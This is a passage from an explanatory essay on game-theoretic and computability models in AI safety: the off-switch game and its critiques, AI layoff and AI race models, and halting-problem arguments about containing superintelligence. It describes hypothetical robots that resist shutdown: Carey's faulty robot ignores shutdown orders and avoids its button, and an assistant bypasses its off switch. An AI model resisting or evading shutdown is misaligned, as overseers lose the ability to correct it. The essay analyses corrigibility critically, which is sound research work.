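E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without waiting, so waiting is never worse. Waiting is strictly better if the robot assigns positive probability both to the action being good and to its being bad. A robot that is sure the action is good but unsure how good gains nothing by waiting.

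The proof depends on the person's choice giving the robot information about U. If lightning disabled the robot half the time, regardless of U, then in the example waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to the older result that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

### A person who makes mistakes

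Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. The robot gets the +10 only when the person correctly allows a good action, and the −10 only when the person wrongly allows a bad one. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e, which is more than the 2 from acting only if *e* is below 40%.

That 40% is also the probability that the robot is wrong to act. If the robot thinks the action is good with probability *p*, waiting is worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1), so waiting is better only when *e* is less than 1 − p. With gains and losses of equal size, a robot that leans towards acting lets the person decide only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 99% sure will wait only for someone who errs less than 1% of the time. If the robot is certain, waiting ties with acting when the person never errs and is worse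 otherwise.

In the paper's own version, people err mostly when little is at stake. The robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and its incentive to wait is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′ is the slope of that function, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the robot's expected loss if the person overruled it at random, regardless of U. The first term is larger when the robot is more uncertain and when the person's choices respond more strongly to U.

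Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't regard a robot's refusal to wait as a flaw. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. The model therefore doesn't imply that an uncertain AI always accepts shutdown.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, either. In the paper's simulations, exaggerated uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to wait but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

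The paper also acknowledges that the game has a single round and that the person is the robot's only source of information about U. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source and then decide for itself. The researchers left the study of errors in the robot's model for future work, but still expected the main insights to generalize.

### Errors in the robot's model

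Carey soon took up the question of errors in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the broader framework in which a robot learns a person's preferences while trying to satisfy them. In Carey's example, a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person, and a safe one is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, in which case the robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

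The faulty robot is still uncertain about what the person wants, but both values it considers possible for the risky action are better than the safe action and shutdown, so nothing the person says can change its choice. Like the naive chatbot user, it has ruled out the one possibility that matters, which here is that the risky action is worse than shutdown. In the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and the true value is −50, it ignores the order to shut down. These cases lower the person's expected result by 2.5, and the other 95% can raise it by at most 1.9, so no strategy gives the person a positive expected result.

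Hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown order helps, because the person can ask for the safe action, order shutdown if the robot does something else, and gain 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot will avoid the situation in which its button works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when it is working properly. Giving it exactly the reward it would otherwise have earned works if avoiding the button slightly lowers its reward, but fails if avoiding the button slightly raises it.

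Carey made up the 10% and the −50, so the example isn't evidence of how often real programmers make such mistakes. It does refute the idea that uncertainty about preferences is enough to make a robot accept shutdown. Carey grants that the 2016 theorem applies if the robot's prior and reward function are free of errors, but points out that people want an off switch mainly for cases where something else has gone wrong. Carey instead proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is faulty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes a related design that ranks several separate objectives in strict order, with safety objectives ahead of the task.

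In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth questions the theorem even for robots without bugs. He uses a hotel example adapted from Russell. An assistant called Rob thinks a hotel room is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking it outright is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because Alice will approve 90% of the time and gain 45 on average when she does.

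Rob can easily lose the 0.5 advantage of asking. If Rob mishears Alice's answer with probability *m* and acts on what it heard, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*m*, which is less than 40 once *m* exceeds about 1.2%. Rob also has no incentive to ask if the question annoys Alice enough to reduce her payoff by more than 0.5.

Neth adds that some reasonable decision-makers turn down free information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may turn it down because the evidence could mislead it. An agent that isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly may also turn it down, and exact Bayesian updating is so hard to compute that real machines can at best approximate it. These arguments show that such agents wouldn't defer in some situations, but not that those situations are common. They still support the paper's title, which claims only that deference isn't guaranteed.

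Other researchers have found that part of the original result still holds when the model is changed. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reworked the model for a robot that can't always trust the person to be rational. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, used machine learning models that learn a person's tastes from choices, for instance between risottos with different amounts of butter. The person sometimes picks at random between options that are almost equally good. They again found that the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences.

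This robustness check supports the claim that uncertainty is necessary within such models, but doesn't show that it is sufficient. Like the original, it assumes that the robot knows how the person's errors arise, so it doesn't address Carey's case of a faulty robot with the wrong model.

### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

Even a perfectly rational person may lack information that the robot has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied this case with Russell as a co-author. In their main example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both players:

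| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always waits, the person must decide based only on the version. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the person switches the assistant off. On version 2.0, it is worth +2 on average, so the person allows it. The average payoff over the four combinations is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

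They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking but asks before running modern code. The person then knows that a request means the code is modern, and refuses it if the version is 1.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the highest possible in this game. The assistant bypasses the off switch half the time, although both players want the same thing and the person makes no mistakes.

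Garber and colleagues also prove a result that explains why the original game was so favorable to waiting. If the person knows everything the robot knows, there is always a best strategy in which the robot waits every time. The original game is an example, because the robot has no private information. If the robot instead knows everything the person knows, there is a best strategy in which it never waits.

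Communication fully solves the problem in the file example. If the assistant can report which kind of code it has, the person can run the code only in the two good cases, for an average payoff of 2, and the assistant can always wait. But when the robot can't report everything it knows, allowing it one more message can change it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. Giving the person more information can also make the robot wait less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the person sees only the first digit of the version number, but sometimes acts alone if the person sees the whole number.

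In all these examples, the robot avoids shutdown because doing so raises the person's own expected payoff, which raises the question of why this should worry anyone. Garber and colleagues reply that the payoffs in such a model may not capture everything people care about. They keep several assumptions of the original game, including a single round, shared payoffs and free human feedback, and they leave open whether their counterintuitive examples resemble common situations. The examples show only that deference is not guaranteed, even when the person is rational and the robot has the right goal.

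### From a theorem to "provably beneficial" AI

Russell initially used the phrase "provably beneficial" to name a goal. In conference slides from January 2017, he called for AI research to reorient "towards provably beneficial systems" (Russell, 2017). In an undated set of slides, he wrote "Provably* beneficial* AI", with asterisks that usually signal a qualification.

*Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* states the claim most carefully. Russell writes that some designs are provably beneficial "at least in simple cases" and under "reasonable (if not strictly true) assumptions." He defines a robot as provably beneficial if the person's expected reward is higher with the robot than without it, whatever the person's actual preferences are.

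The basic game nearly meets this definition. A person for whom the action is worth +10 gains 10, and one for whom it is worth −10 switches the robot off and gets 0, the same as without a robot, so "no lower" would be more accurate than "higher." But the guarantee holds only if the person is rational. If people err half the time, the robot in the example acts at once, and anyone for whom the action is worth −10 loses 10. The robot is then beneficial only on average, and only if its probabilities are right.

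In a TED talk that April, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) said a theorem shows that "such a robot is provably beneficial to the human." He immediately called this a very simple example and a first step. The talk also assumed a rational person, but presented this as part of the robot's reasoning that the human will switch it off only if it is doing something wrong. When the host asked why designers don't hard-wire robots to comply with every attempt to switch them off, Russell said that would be "a terrible idea" and gave the example of a five-year-old in a self-driving car.

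Some of Russell's later statements leave out conditions that the theorem needs. Slides from February 2019 follow a diagram of the game with the line "Theorem: robot is provably beneficial." In a New York Times op-ed that October, Russell (2019) wrote that "machines will always defer to humans" if designers build in uncertainty about objectives. "Always" contradicts both the 2016 paper and the answer about the five-year-old. The book *Human Compatible*, published the same year, is more cautious and concedes that researchers are a long way from proving such a theorem for really intelligent machines in the real world. A later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, calls uncertainty "crucial" to building provably beneficial systems "of arbitrary intelligence." That wording treats uncertainty as necessary, but it applies the idea to machines far beyond any that the theorem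 covers.

Russell and Peter Norvig make a different mistake in their textbook. In the introduction, they promise to show that a machine has a positive incentive to allow shutdown if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective. This is false of machines in general, because a designer could reward a machine for shutting down. It isn't quite true in the game either, since a robot that knows an action is good, but not how good, has no reason to wait.

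Readers of *Human Compatible* mostly took away the conclusion. Skeptic's *Stuart Russell — Human Compatible* (2020) told subscribers that the new approach would let us create machines that are "provably deferential and provably beneficial", without giving any conditions. "Provably deferential" is the stronger claim, and the toddler example rules it out. In a short summary, The Roots of Progress' *Human Compatible* said that programming in uncertainty "will cause" an AI to defer to us and even let us shut it down. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) attributed the claim more carefully, reporting that Russell *contends* uncertainty will keep AI systems safe.

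Journalists covering the paper on reward-seeking agents left out conditions that the researchers had stated. With the off-switch theorem, one of the researchers behind it left out the conditions in a newspaper article.

### Robots by design and language models by training

The game is a good counterexample to the claim that any machine with a goal must have a reason to resist shutdown, and it identifies what a designer would need to change. The robot has a reason to leave its switch alone because it treats a person's decision to press the switch as evidence that the robot's action was bad. Uncertainty alone is not enough, since a robot that can't learn anything more about its objective will behave exactly as if the average of the possible objectives were its real one.

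A designer can take this as advice about how to specify a robot's objective, but nobody specifies a language model's objective this way. Developers train the model on text and on people's ratings of its answers. They don't give it a probability distribution over how much each action is worth to the user. Neth accepts for the sake of argument that AI agents follow decision rules such as maximizing expected utility, but notes that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule. If a chatbot writes "I may have misunderstood what you want," that doesn't show that it would weigh its own chance of error against the user's before deciding whether to stop.

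If a language model accepted shutdown in a test, that would not confirm the off-switch model either, because training might simply have rewarded obedience. Researchers could try to tell the two explanations apart by varying who gives the order and how clear the task is. A system that deferred because it was uncertain, as in the game, would comply less readily when the operator seemed confused or when it had stronger evidence about what the operator wanted. A system trained only to obey would comply about equally in all these cases.

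Finding the game's mechanism in a real system would be only partly reassuring, because the incentive to defer shrinks as the system becomes more confident. At the TED talk, Russell answered a related worry by saying that the robot will "only become more certain as it becomes more correct." That is reasonable to expect of a robot with a sound model of people. But Carey's faulty robot is certain from the start that the harmful action is best, and the person at the off switch can't persuade it otherwise.

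## Game models of AI layoffs and AI races

The models so far have mostly involved one machine and one person. Game theory also covers groups, in which everyone may choose sensibly and still end up worse off than if they had all held back. Two such models have become popular in arguments about AI. In one, firms use AI to replace workers who are also their customers. In the other, developers racing to build the first powerful AI cut back on safety to finish sooner.

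### Four firms and their customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model in which firms keep replacing workers with AI even when they know that layoffs are shrinking demand for their own products.

Suppose four identical firms share a market's revenue equally. Each worker earns 60 and spends all of it on the four firms' products. AI can do the same job for 30, and a laid-off worker has no other income. Automating one job therefore saves a firm 30 and removes 60 of demand. The firm bears only a quarter of that loss, so it gains 30 − 15 = 15. The other three firms lose 15 each, and the four together lose 30.

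If every firm automates one job, each gains 15 from its own decision and loses 45 from the others' decisions, so it ends up 30 worse off. But a firm that kept its worker while the others automated would be 45 worse off. Automating is a dominant strategy because it leaves a firm 15 better off than keeping its worker, whatever the others do. A game like this, in which everyone has a dominant strategy but all would be better off if nobody followed it, is a *prisoner's dilemma*.

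In the paper's notation, each of *N* firms pays a wage *w* for a job, or *c* if AI does it, so automating saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Workers spend a share λ of their income in the market, and displaced workers recover a share η of their old wage, so each automated job removes ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w* of demand. An individual firm profits from automating when *s* is greater than ℓ/*N*, but the firms as a group profit only when *s* is greater than ℓ. More competition therefore makes the problem worse. With the numbers above, a monopolist would lose 30 by automating and each of two firms would break even, but three or more firms would all automate.

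The result depends on how much income displaced workers recover. If they recover 60%, each automated job reduces demand by only 24, and the four firms together gain 6 from each automated job instead of taking a loss.

That calculation leaves out the cost of fitting AI into a firm's work, which the paper's main version includes. Suppose this cost is close to zero for the first job a firm automates and rises steadily to 48 for the last. When displaced workers recover 60% of their income, a firm gains 30 − 6 = 24 per job before this cost, so it automates half its jobs. Firms as a group gain only 6 per job before this cost, so they would do best to stop at one-eighth. With half the jobs automated, the cost averages 12 per automated job, so each firm is again worse off than if nobody had automated anything, this time by 6 per automated job. The gap between what firms do and what would be best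 for them as a group closes completely only when displaced workers recover all their income.

### Why a tax works in the model

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six remedies. A universal basic income adds the same demand whether or not a firm automates, so the firm still gains 15 by automating a job. A 40% tax on profits would reduce that gain to 9 but not eliminate it. Retraining helps to the extent that it raises workers' later income, and giving workers a share of profits returns some of the lost spending to the market. Voluntary agreements fail because each firm gains by breaking them.

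The sixth remedy is a *Pigouvian tax*, a charge equal to the harm a decision does to others. Here it would be ℓ(1 − 1/N), or 45 per automated job. Automating a job would then cost the firm 30, the same as it costs the group. At 60% recovery, the tax would fall to 18 and would cut the firm's gain from 24 to 6, again the same as the group's.

The paper's original abstract states that "only" such a tax can eliminate the problem. That is true among the six remedies, but in the model a legal limit on the share of jobs that firms automate would work equally well, and so would a subsidy of 45 for every job a firm keeps. The abstract also lists upskilling among the remedies that fail, although by the paper's formula the problem vanishes once displaced workers recover their full income. The paper's reason for ruling out full recovery is empirical. Past layoffs caused workers large and lasting losses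 of earnings, and according to the paper, there is little evidence yet that AI will be different.

The claim is softer in a later version of the abstract, which Ganz (2026) quoted in August in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.* That version drops the word "only" and describes the model as one "of a transitioning economy."

### Where the worker's wage goes

Before automation, the worker in the example has 60 to spend. Afterwards, the firm's owners have 30 more and the AI supplier receives the other 30, so total income is unchanged. Demand falls by 60 because, by assumption, neither the owners nor the supplier spends the money in this market.

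Economists had raised this point against a similar story, in which Citrini Research imagined AI causing demand to collapse. Finviz reported that Gerard MacDonell, founder of Front Harbor Macro Research, replied that production generates income, which must go to someone who will probably spend it.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas partly answer this objection in an extension where owners spend some of their profits in the market. That share would have to be at least ℓ/s to remove the problem. In the first example this is 200%, which is impossible, but at 60% recovery it is 80%. The extension still leaves out the AI supplier's spending. They argue that a single-sector model understates the danger, because layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all of them. But an economy with many sectors also includes the supplier's employees and shareholders, and the other things that owners buy, so the simplification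 could err in either direction.

The model also measures welfare in money rather than goods. If AI produces more per job than a worker did, prices fall and each dollar buys more. The paper acknowledges that its measure misses this gain, and says it is not claiming that better AI makes people worse off overall.

The problem survives several robustness checks, though some weaken it. Suppose layoffs push the wage in the first example down from 60 to 40. Automating a job then saves a firm only 10 and removes 40 of demand. With four firms, each bears a quarter of that loss, which is also 10, so a firm no longer gains by automating. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Pyrrhic resolution, since workers are left with low wages instead of no jobs. But every version of the model assumes that displaced workers spend less and that other people's spending doesn't fully make up the difference, so these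 checks can't show whether that is true of a real economy.

*The Capability Transfer* (2026) adds another check by assuming that automation also reduces displaced workers' ability to find new work. If all firms are identical, two effects cancel exactly and the recommended tax stays the same. If firms automate at different rates, the total loss is larger than the original model implies.

In models that include more of the economy, automation can either raise or lower consumption. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) allows prices to adjust and households to save and own shares in the machines. Automation lowers long-run consumption when it makes retraining harder, makes existing equipment obsolete and concentrates ownership, and when low-skilled workers are heavily exposed. It raises consumption when productivity grows faster and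 more people own the gains. Reversing only the retraining assumption, with the amount of automation held fixed, also raises consumption substantially. Bayraktar calls the low-consumption scenario a stress test rather than a central estimate, and a rough comparison with American data puts the current economy near the boundary between lower and higher consumption.

In the most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed by 2030, while the economy grows by 15% a year. A model can therefore produce mass layoffs without a shrinking economy.

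### The same firms in a coordination game

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) changes the firms' payoffs. In its model, a firm that keeps its full team earns more from each extra customer, because people can customize the work, check it and take responsibility for it. But the firm has to pay the team even when customers are scarce.

Suppose each firm's full team costs 100, workers spend half their wages locally, and demand from elsewhere is 150. A full team earns a firm an extra 30 cents for every dollar of market size, and AI could replace 55% of the team, saving 55. If the other firms all keep their teams, the market is worth 150 + 50 = 200. A full team then earns the firm an extra 60, which is more than the 55 saved by automating, so the firm keeps its team. If the others all automate, wages fall to 45 per firm and the market shrinks to 150 + 22.5 = 172.5. A full team then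 earns an extra 51.75, which is less than 55, so the firm automates too.

This is a *coordination game*, in which a player's best choice depends on what they expect others to do. Either outcome can persist, although every firm earns more when all keep their teams. The example holds wages fixed, but Banerjee and Wang show that both outcomes can still persist when wages adjust. Their model also includes the layoff trap as a special case, in which payroll affects demand too weakly to change any firm's best choice.

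The two games call for different policies. In a prisoner's dilemma, firms go back to automating as soon as the tax ends. In a coordination game, temporary support can move firms to the better outcome, which then lasts because each firm prefers it. The support may have to continue after most firms have begun rebuilding their teams, because fear that others will automate can restart the decline. Banerjee and Wang also recommend a lasting correction, because each firm ignores how its payroll benefits everyone else.

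The game that firms are in depends on whether human teams earn more from additional customers, and how much more. Data on firms' revenue and staffing could help answer both questions. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose testing the original model by looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, since ordinary models of competition predict that a cost-saving technology will raise profits.

### From "if" to "mathematical proof"

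The abstract begins with the condition "If AI displaces human workers faster than the economy can reabsorb them." Boston University's press release, published by TMCnet as *New BU Research Reveals an "AI Layoff Trap"* (2026), keeps that condition in its first sentence. It also explains that if displaced workers quickly find better-paid jobs, the result reverses and firms automate too slowly. It adds that the model provides "a mechanism, not a verdict," and that detecting the effect would take more displacement than has occurred so far.

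Six weeks earlier, The London Economic's *Economists publish mathematical proof that AI will destroy the economy* (2026) had given a very different account. The "if" at the end of the article concerns whether "the paper's mathematics hold", not whether displaced workers find good jobs.

The article also describes a spiral in which layoffs reduce demand and falling demand causes more layoffs. ProPakistani's *Shocking Math Predicts AI Adoption to End All Jobs* describes the same spiral and attributes it to the model. But in the paper's basic model, each firm chooses once, and its best choice doesn't depend on how much the others automate, which is why automating is a dominant strategy. A spiral needs something like Banerjee and Wang's payoffs, where a smaller market makes a full team less worthwhile.

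The London Economic quotes a line from the paper about firms automating their way to "boundless productivity and zero demand." In the model, if firms automate every job and workers recover none of their lost income, the demand that remains is whatever comes from sources other than these workers' wages, and it is zero only if there are no such sources.

ProPakistani writes in its first paragraph that a downturn could follow "under certain conditions", but its headline omits that qualifier. Both outlets call the paper peer-reviewed, but the EconPapers catalogue lists it as a preprint and gives no journal.

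Raw Story's *Economist flags 'hard proof' of imminent economic collapse* relied on a post by the economist Chris Blattman. The post began "Like most economic models" and described the study as "not a useful simplification or thought experiment, but hard proof of the future". Raw Story reported the post as a dire warning, but it reads much more naturally as a joke about people who mistake models for proof.

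A reader can describe the mechanism correctly without understanding the equations. Ganz, who admits not understanding the mathematics, recognized it as Marx's idea that competition forces firms to undermine the system they depend on. The formal version adds the conditions under which this happens, which the headlines left out.

### Racing to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an older paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, applies similar reasoning to the companies or countries that develop AI. In its model, several teams compete to build a transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

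A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose everyone knows that the best team's capability is 0.9 and the second-best's is 0.6, with an enmity of 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 0.4. The second team can beat that with a safety level of 0.19, and it would rather win with a 19% chance of a safe outcome than lose. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety level to 0.3, the size of its lead, which means it wins with a 70% chance of disaster.

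At an enmity of one-half, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6 and still win. The second team then gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from losing, and it couldn't get more by winning. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with two others, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which nobody knows any, including their own. Solving the model gives these chances of disaster:

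| Teams | Maximum capability μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | ½ | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | ½ | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The danger falls as μ rises, because differences in skill then matter more than the speed a team can gain by cutting corners. It also falls as enmity falls. Adding teams raises the danger in every case in the table, mainly because it narrows the gap between the leader and its closest rival.

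However, adding teams does not always increase the danger. If μ is 4, enmity is one-half and teams know only their own capability, adding a third team lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 3.1%. The best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, and a more capable team can be careful with less risk of losing the race.

The paper's most surprising finding, as its abstract summarizes it, is that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own. Knowing neither is safest in every row of the table, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell when cutting corners would win the race. But the last two rows don't fit the rest of the summary, because at an enmity of one-half, teams that know everyone's capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own.

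Nobody has measured μ or *e* for real AI developers, so none of these percentages is an estimate of the risk from a real race.

### What later models change

In the 2016 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager relaxed this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). In their version, a lead only makes winning more likely, by an amount that depends on how *decisive* the race is. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a little corner-cutting then raises a team's chance of winning by more.

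In the same model, learning a rival's capability can raise or lower risk. Rivals may take fewer risks if they discover that they are far apart, or more if they discover that they are nearly level. Making capabilities public is usually safer than leaving each side to know only its own, except when the race is highly decisive.

The conclusion that a close race is dangerous therefore still holds, but the general warning about information doesn't. This matters for policy because governments are considering how much AI developers should disclose about their systems. The earlier paper seems to support secrecy, while the later one often supports openness. Neither settles the question without evidence about how decisive a real race would be.

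*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models developers who take many steps towards a prize. Those who skip safety precautions move faster but may lose everything. The model tracks which behavior spreads as developers copy those who do better. Unsafe behavior can spread even when everyone would be better off with safe behavior, and a rule requiring safety would then help. But when the risk is low enough and the benefit of speed large enough, the same rule would leave developers worse off.

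### One race, three games

The model by Han and colleagues also shows how the game itself can change. Suppose two labs compete for a prize so large that nothing else matters. If both are careful, they share it and get 50 each. Cutting corners makes a lab 1.5 times as fast, and faster success is worth proportionally more. If only one lab cuts corners, it gets 150 unless its project ends in disaster, and the careful lab gets nothing either way. If both cut corners, each gets 75 unless disaster strikes.

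| Chance of disaster when cutting corners | Both careful | One cuts corners, one is careful | Both cut corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 each | 120 and 0 | 60 each |
| 50% | 50 each | 75 and 0 | 37.5 each |
| 70% | 50 each | 45 and 0 | 22.5 each |

At 20%, both labs cut corners and both are better off for it, at least if the harm falls only on them. At 50%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither did.

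At 70%, the labs are in a coordination game. If a lab expects its rival to be careful, it gets 50 by being careful too and 45 by cutting corners. If it expects its rival to cut corners, it gets 22.5 by doing the same and nothing by being careful. The labs can therefore end up racing because each believes a race is unavoidable.

The table also assumes that a careful lab gets nothing when its reckless rival fails. If the careful lab instead collected the full prize of 100 in that case, it would get 70 on average in the last row, and being careful would be best whatever the rival did. But if the rival's failure killed everyone, the careful lab would still get nothing.

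### Arguments for slowing down and for speeding up

People who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma draw opposite conclusions from it. Some argue that since a developer that slows down alone will fall behind, all developers must slow down together under enforced rules. The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, follows this pattern. It described AI labs as locked in an "out-of-control race", asked all of them for a verifiable pause of at least six months, and called on governments to impose one if the labs didn't act quickly.

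Others start from the same payoffs and argue that since the rival (usually China in American debates) will race anyway, slowing down only lets it win. This conclusion follows for a single player in a prisoner's dilemma who cannot enforce an agreement. The disagreement is about whether an enforceable agreement is possible, and the payoff table contains no information about that.

A subtler argument for speed is that a country with a large lead can give up some of it to improve safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this in *Situational Awareness* (2024). The 2016 race model supports part of the argument, because the leader's safety level rises with its lead. But leads in that model come from a random draw, and a team can speed up only by sacrificing safety. If one country's push for a larger lead prompts its rival to push just as hard, the lead may not grow. To test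 the argument, a model would have to let both sides invest in capability and respond to each other's investments.

In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace argued that people too readily treat AI development as an arms race. If the technology is dangerous enough to whoever builds it, a country may be better off slowing down, even without a treaty and while its rival races.

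Anyone who applies one of these games to a real race has to say what each side would do if it knew the other had stopped. A government that would carry on anyway may be in a prisoner's dilemma, and inspections alone won't persuade it to stop. If each government would stop once it was sure the other would too, reliable inspections might be enough. Their public statements are weak evidence of what they would do, because a government that intends to keep racing has good reason to claim it would stop if its rival did.

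## Proofs that AI safety is impossible and proofs that it can be guaranteed

Several researchers have used theorems from computer science to argue that nobody can ensure that an advanced AI is safe, whoever builds it. Others argue that safety can be ensured, but only by mathematical proof.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts up from 1 and stops at ten will halt, while one that counts up from 1 and stops at a negative number never will. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can tell the two kinds apart in every case:

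1. Suppose someone wrote a program called HALTS. It takes any program and any input, always finishes, and always answers correctly whether that program halts on that input.
2. Someone could then use it to write a program called CONTRARY. Given a program P, CONTRARY uses HALTS to find out whether P halts when its input is its own code. If the answer is yes, CONTRARY loops forever. If the answer is no, CONTRARY stops.
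3. Now run CONTRARY on its own code. If HALTS answers that it will stop, it loops forever, and if HALTS answers that it will loop, it stops. HALTS is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

Computer scientists call a question like this *undecidable*, meaning that no single procedure always finishes with the right answer. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to any property of a program's behavior that some programs have and others lack, such as ever printing the word "hello." Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties of how a program is written, such as its number of lines. Nor does it apply to whether a program prints "hello" in its first million steps, because a checker can run the program for that long and see whether it does.

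### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that no checker can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. The proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which first runs another program, T, in isolation so that T can't affect anyone. If T finishes, HaltHarm then harms people.

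HaltHarm is therefore harmful only if T halts. A checker that could always detect harm could also determine whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

The proof is correct, but it doesn't depend on the machine's intelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues connect it to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, including programs that harm people. A laptop can do that too, apart from limits on memory. They acknowledge that people use smartphones every day without any proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. They also quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine.

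HaltHarm also runs whatever program it is given, which an AI able to run any program need not do. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, points out that engineers could design an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary programs.

### No method for all programs

The theorem establishes that no method works for all programs. It does not follow that no program can be checked. CSER gives an example that anyone can check at a glance:

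```
print("I am not dangerous")
```

In the same way, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof.

Even a program with an unpredictable part can have predictable properties. Suppose an AI runs on an isolated computer and can do nothing except return an answer to this program:

```
answer = ai(question)
if answer == "yes":
    print("yes")
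else:
    print("no")
```

Proving that this program never prints anything but "yes" or "no" doesn't require understanding the AI. This property is much weaker than harmlessness, since a wrong "yes" could still do damage.

But people can't check every program. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and harm someone if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is harmless, but by a theorem of Kurt Gödel the axioms then can't prove their own consistency, so they can't prove that the program is harmless. Such programs exist, although CSER notes that writing one takes deliberate effort.

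Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with *busy beavers*, the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before halting. In 2021, they noted that nobody had settled which machine with five internal states was the busy beaver, because about 40 such machines seemed to run forever but nobody had proved that they did. An online collaboration settled it in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. No general method exists for finding busy beavers of every size, but people can still solve particular cases.

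The paper's definition of containment is also very demanding, because a control system must stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A checker that approves only programs with a valid proof of safety will never let a harmful one through if its definition of safety is right, but it will refuse some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that any practical checker will have at least a small error rate, but all of its errors could be refusals of harmless programs.

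They argue that restricting an AI to programs that people can verify would make it useless against epidemics, poverty and climate change. That may be true, but it's a judgment about which programs people need, and the theorem doesn't establish it.

The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. If it receives no new input and runs for more than 2ⁿ steps, it must have repeated a state, so it will loop forever. Halting is therefore decidable in principle for such a computer. This rarely helps in practice, since 300 bits have more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. The obstacle for real machines is the amount of computation required, which an undecidability theorem doesn't measure.

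### "Fundamentally impossible to control"

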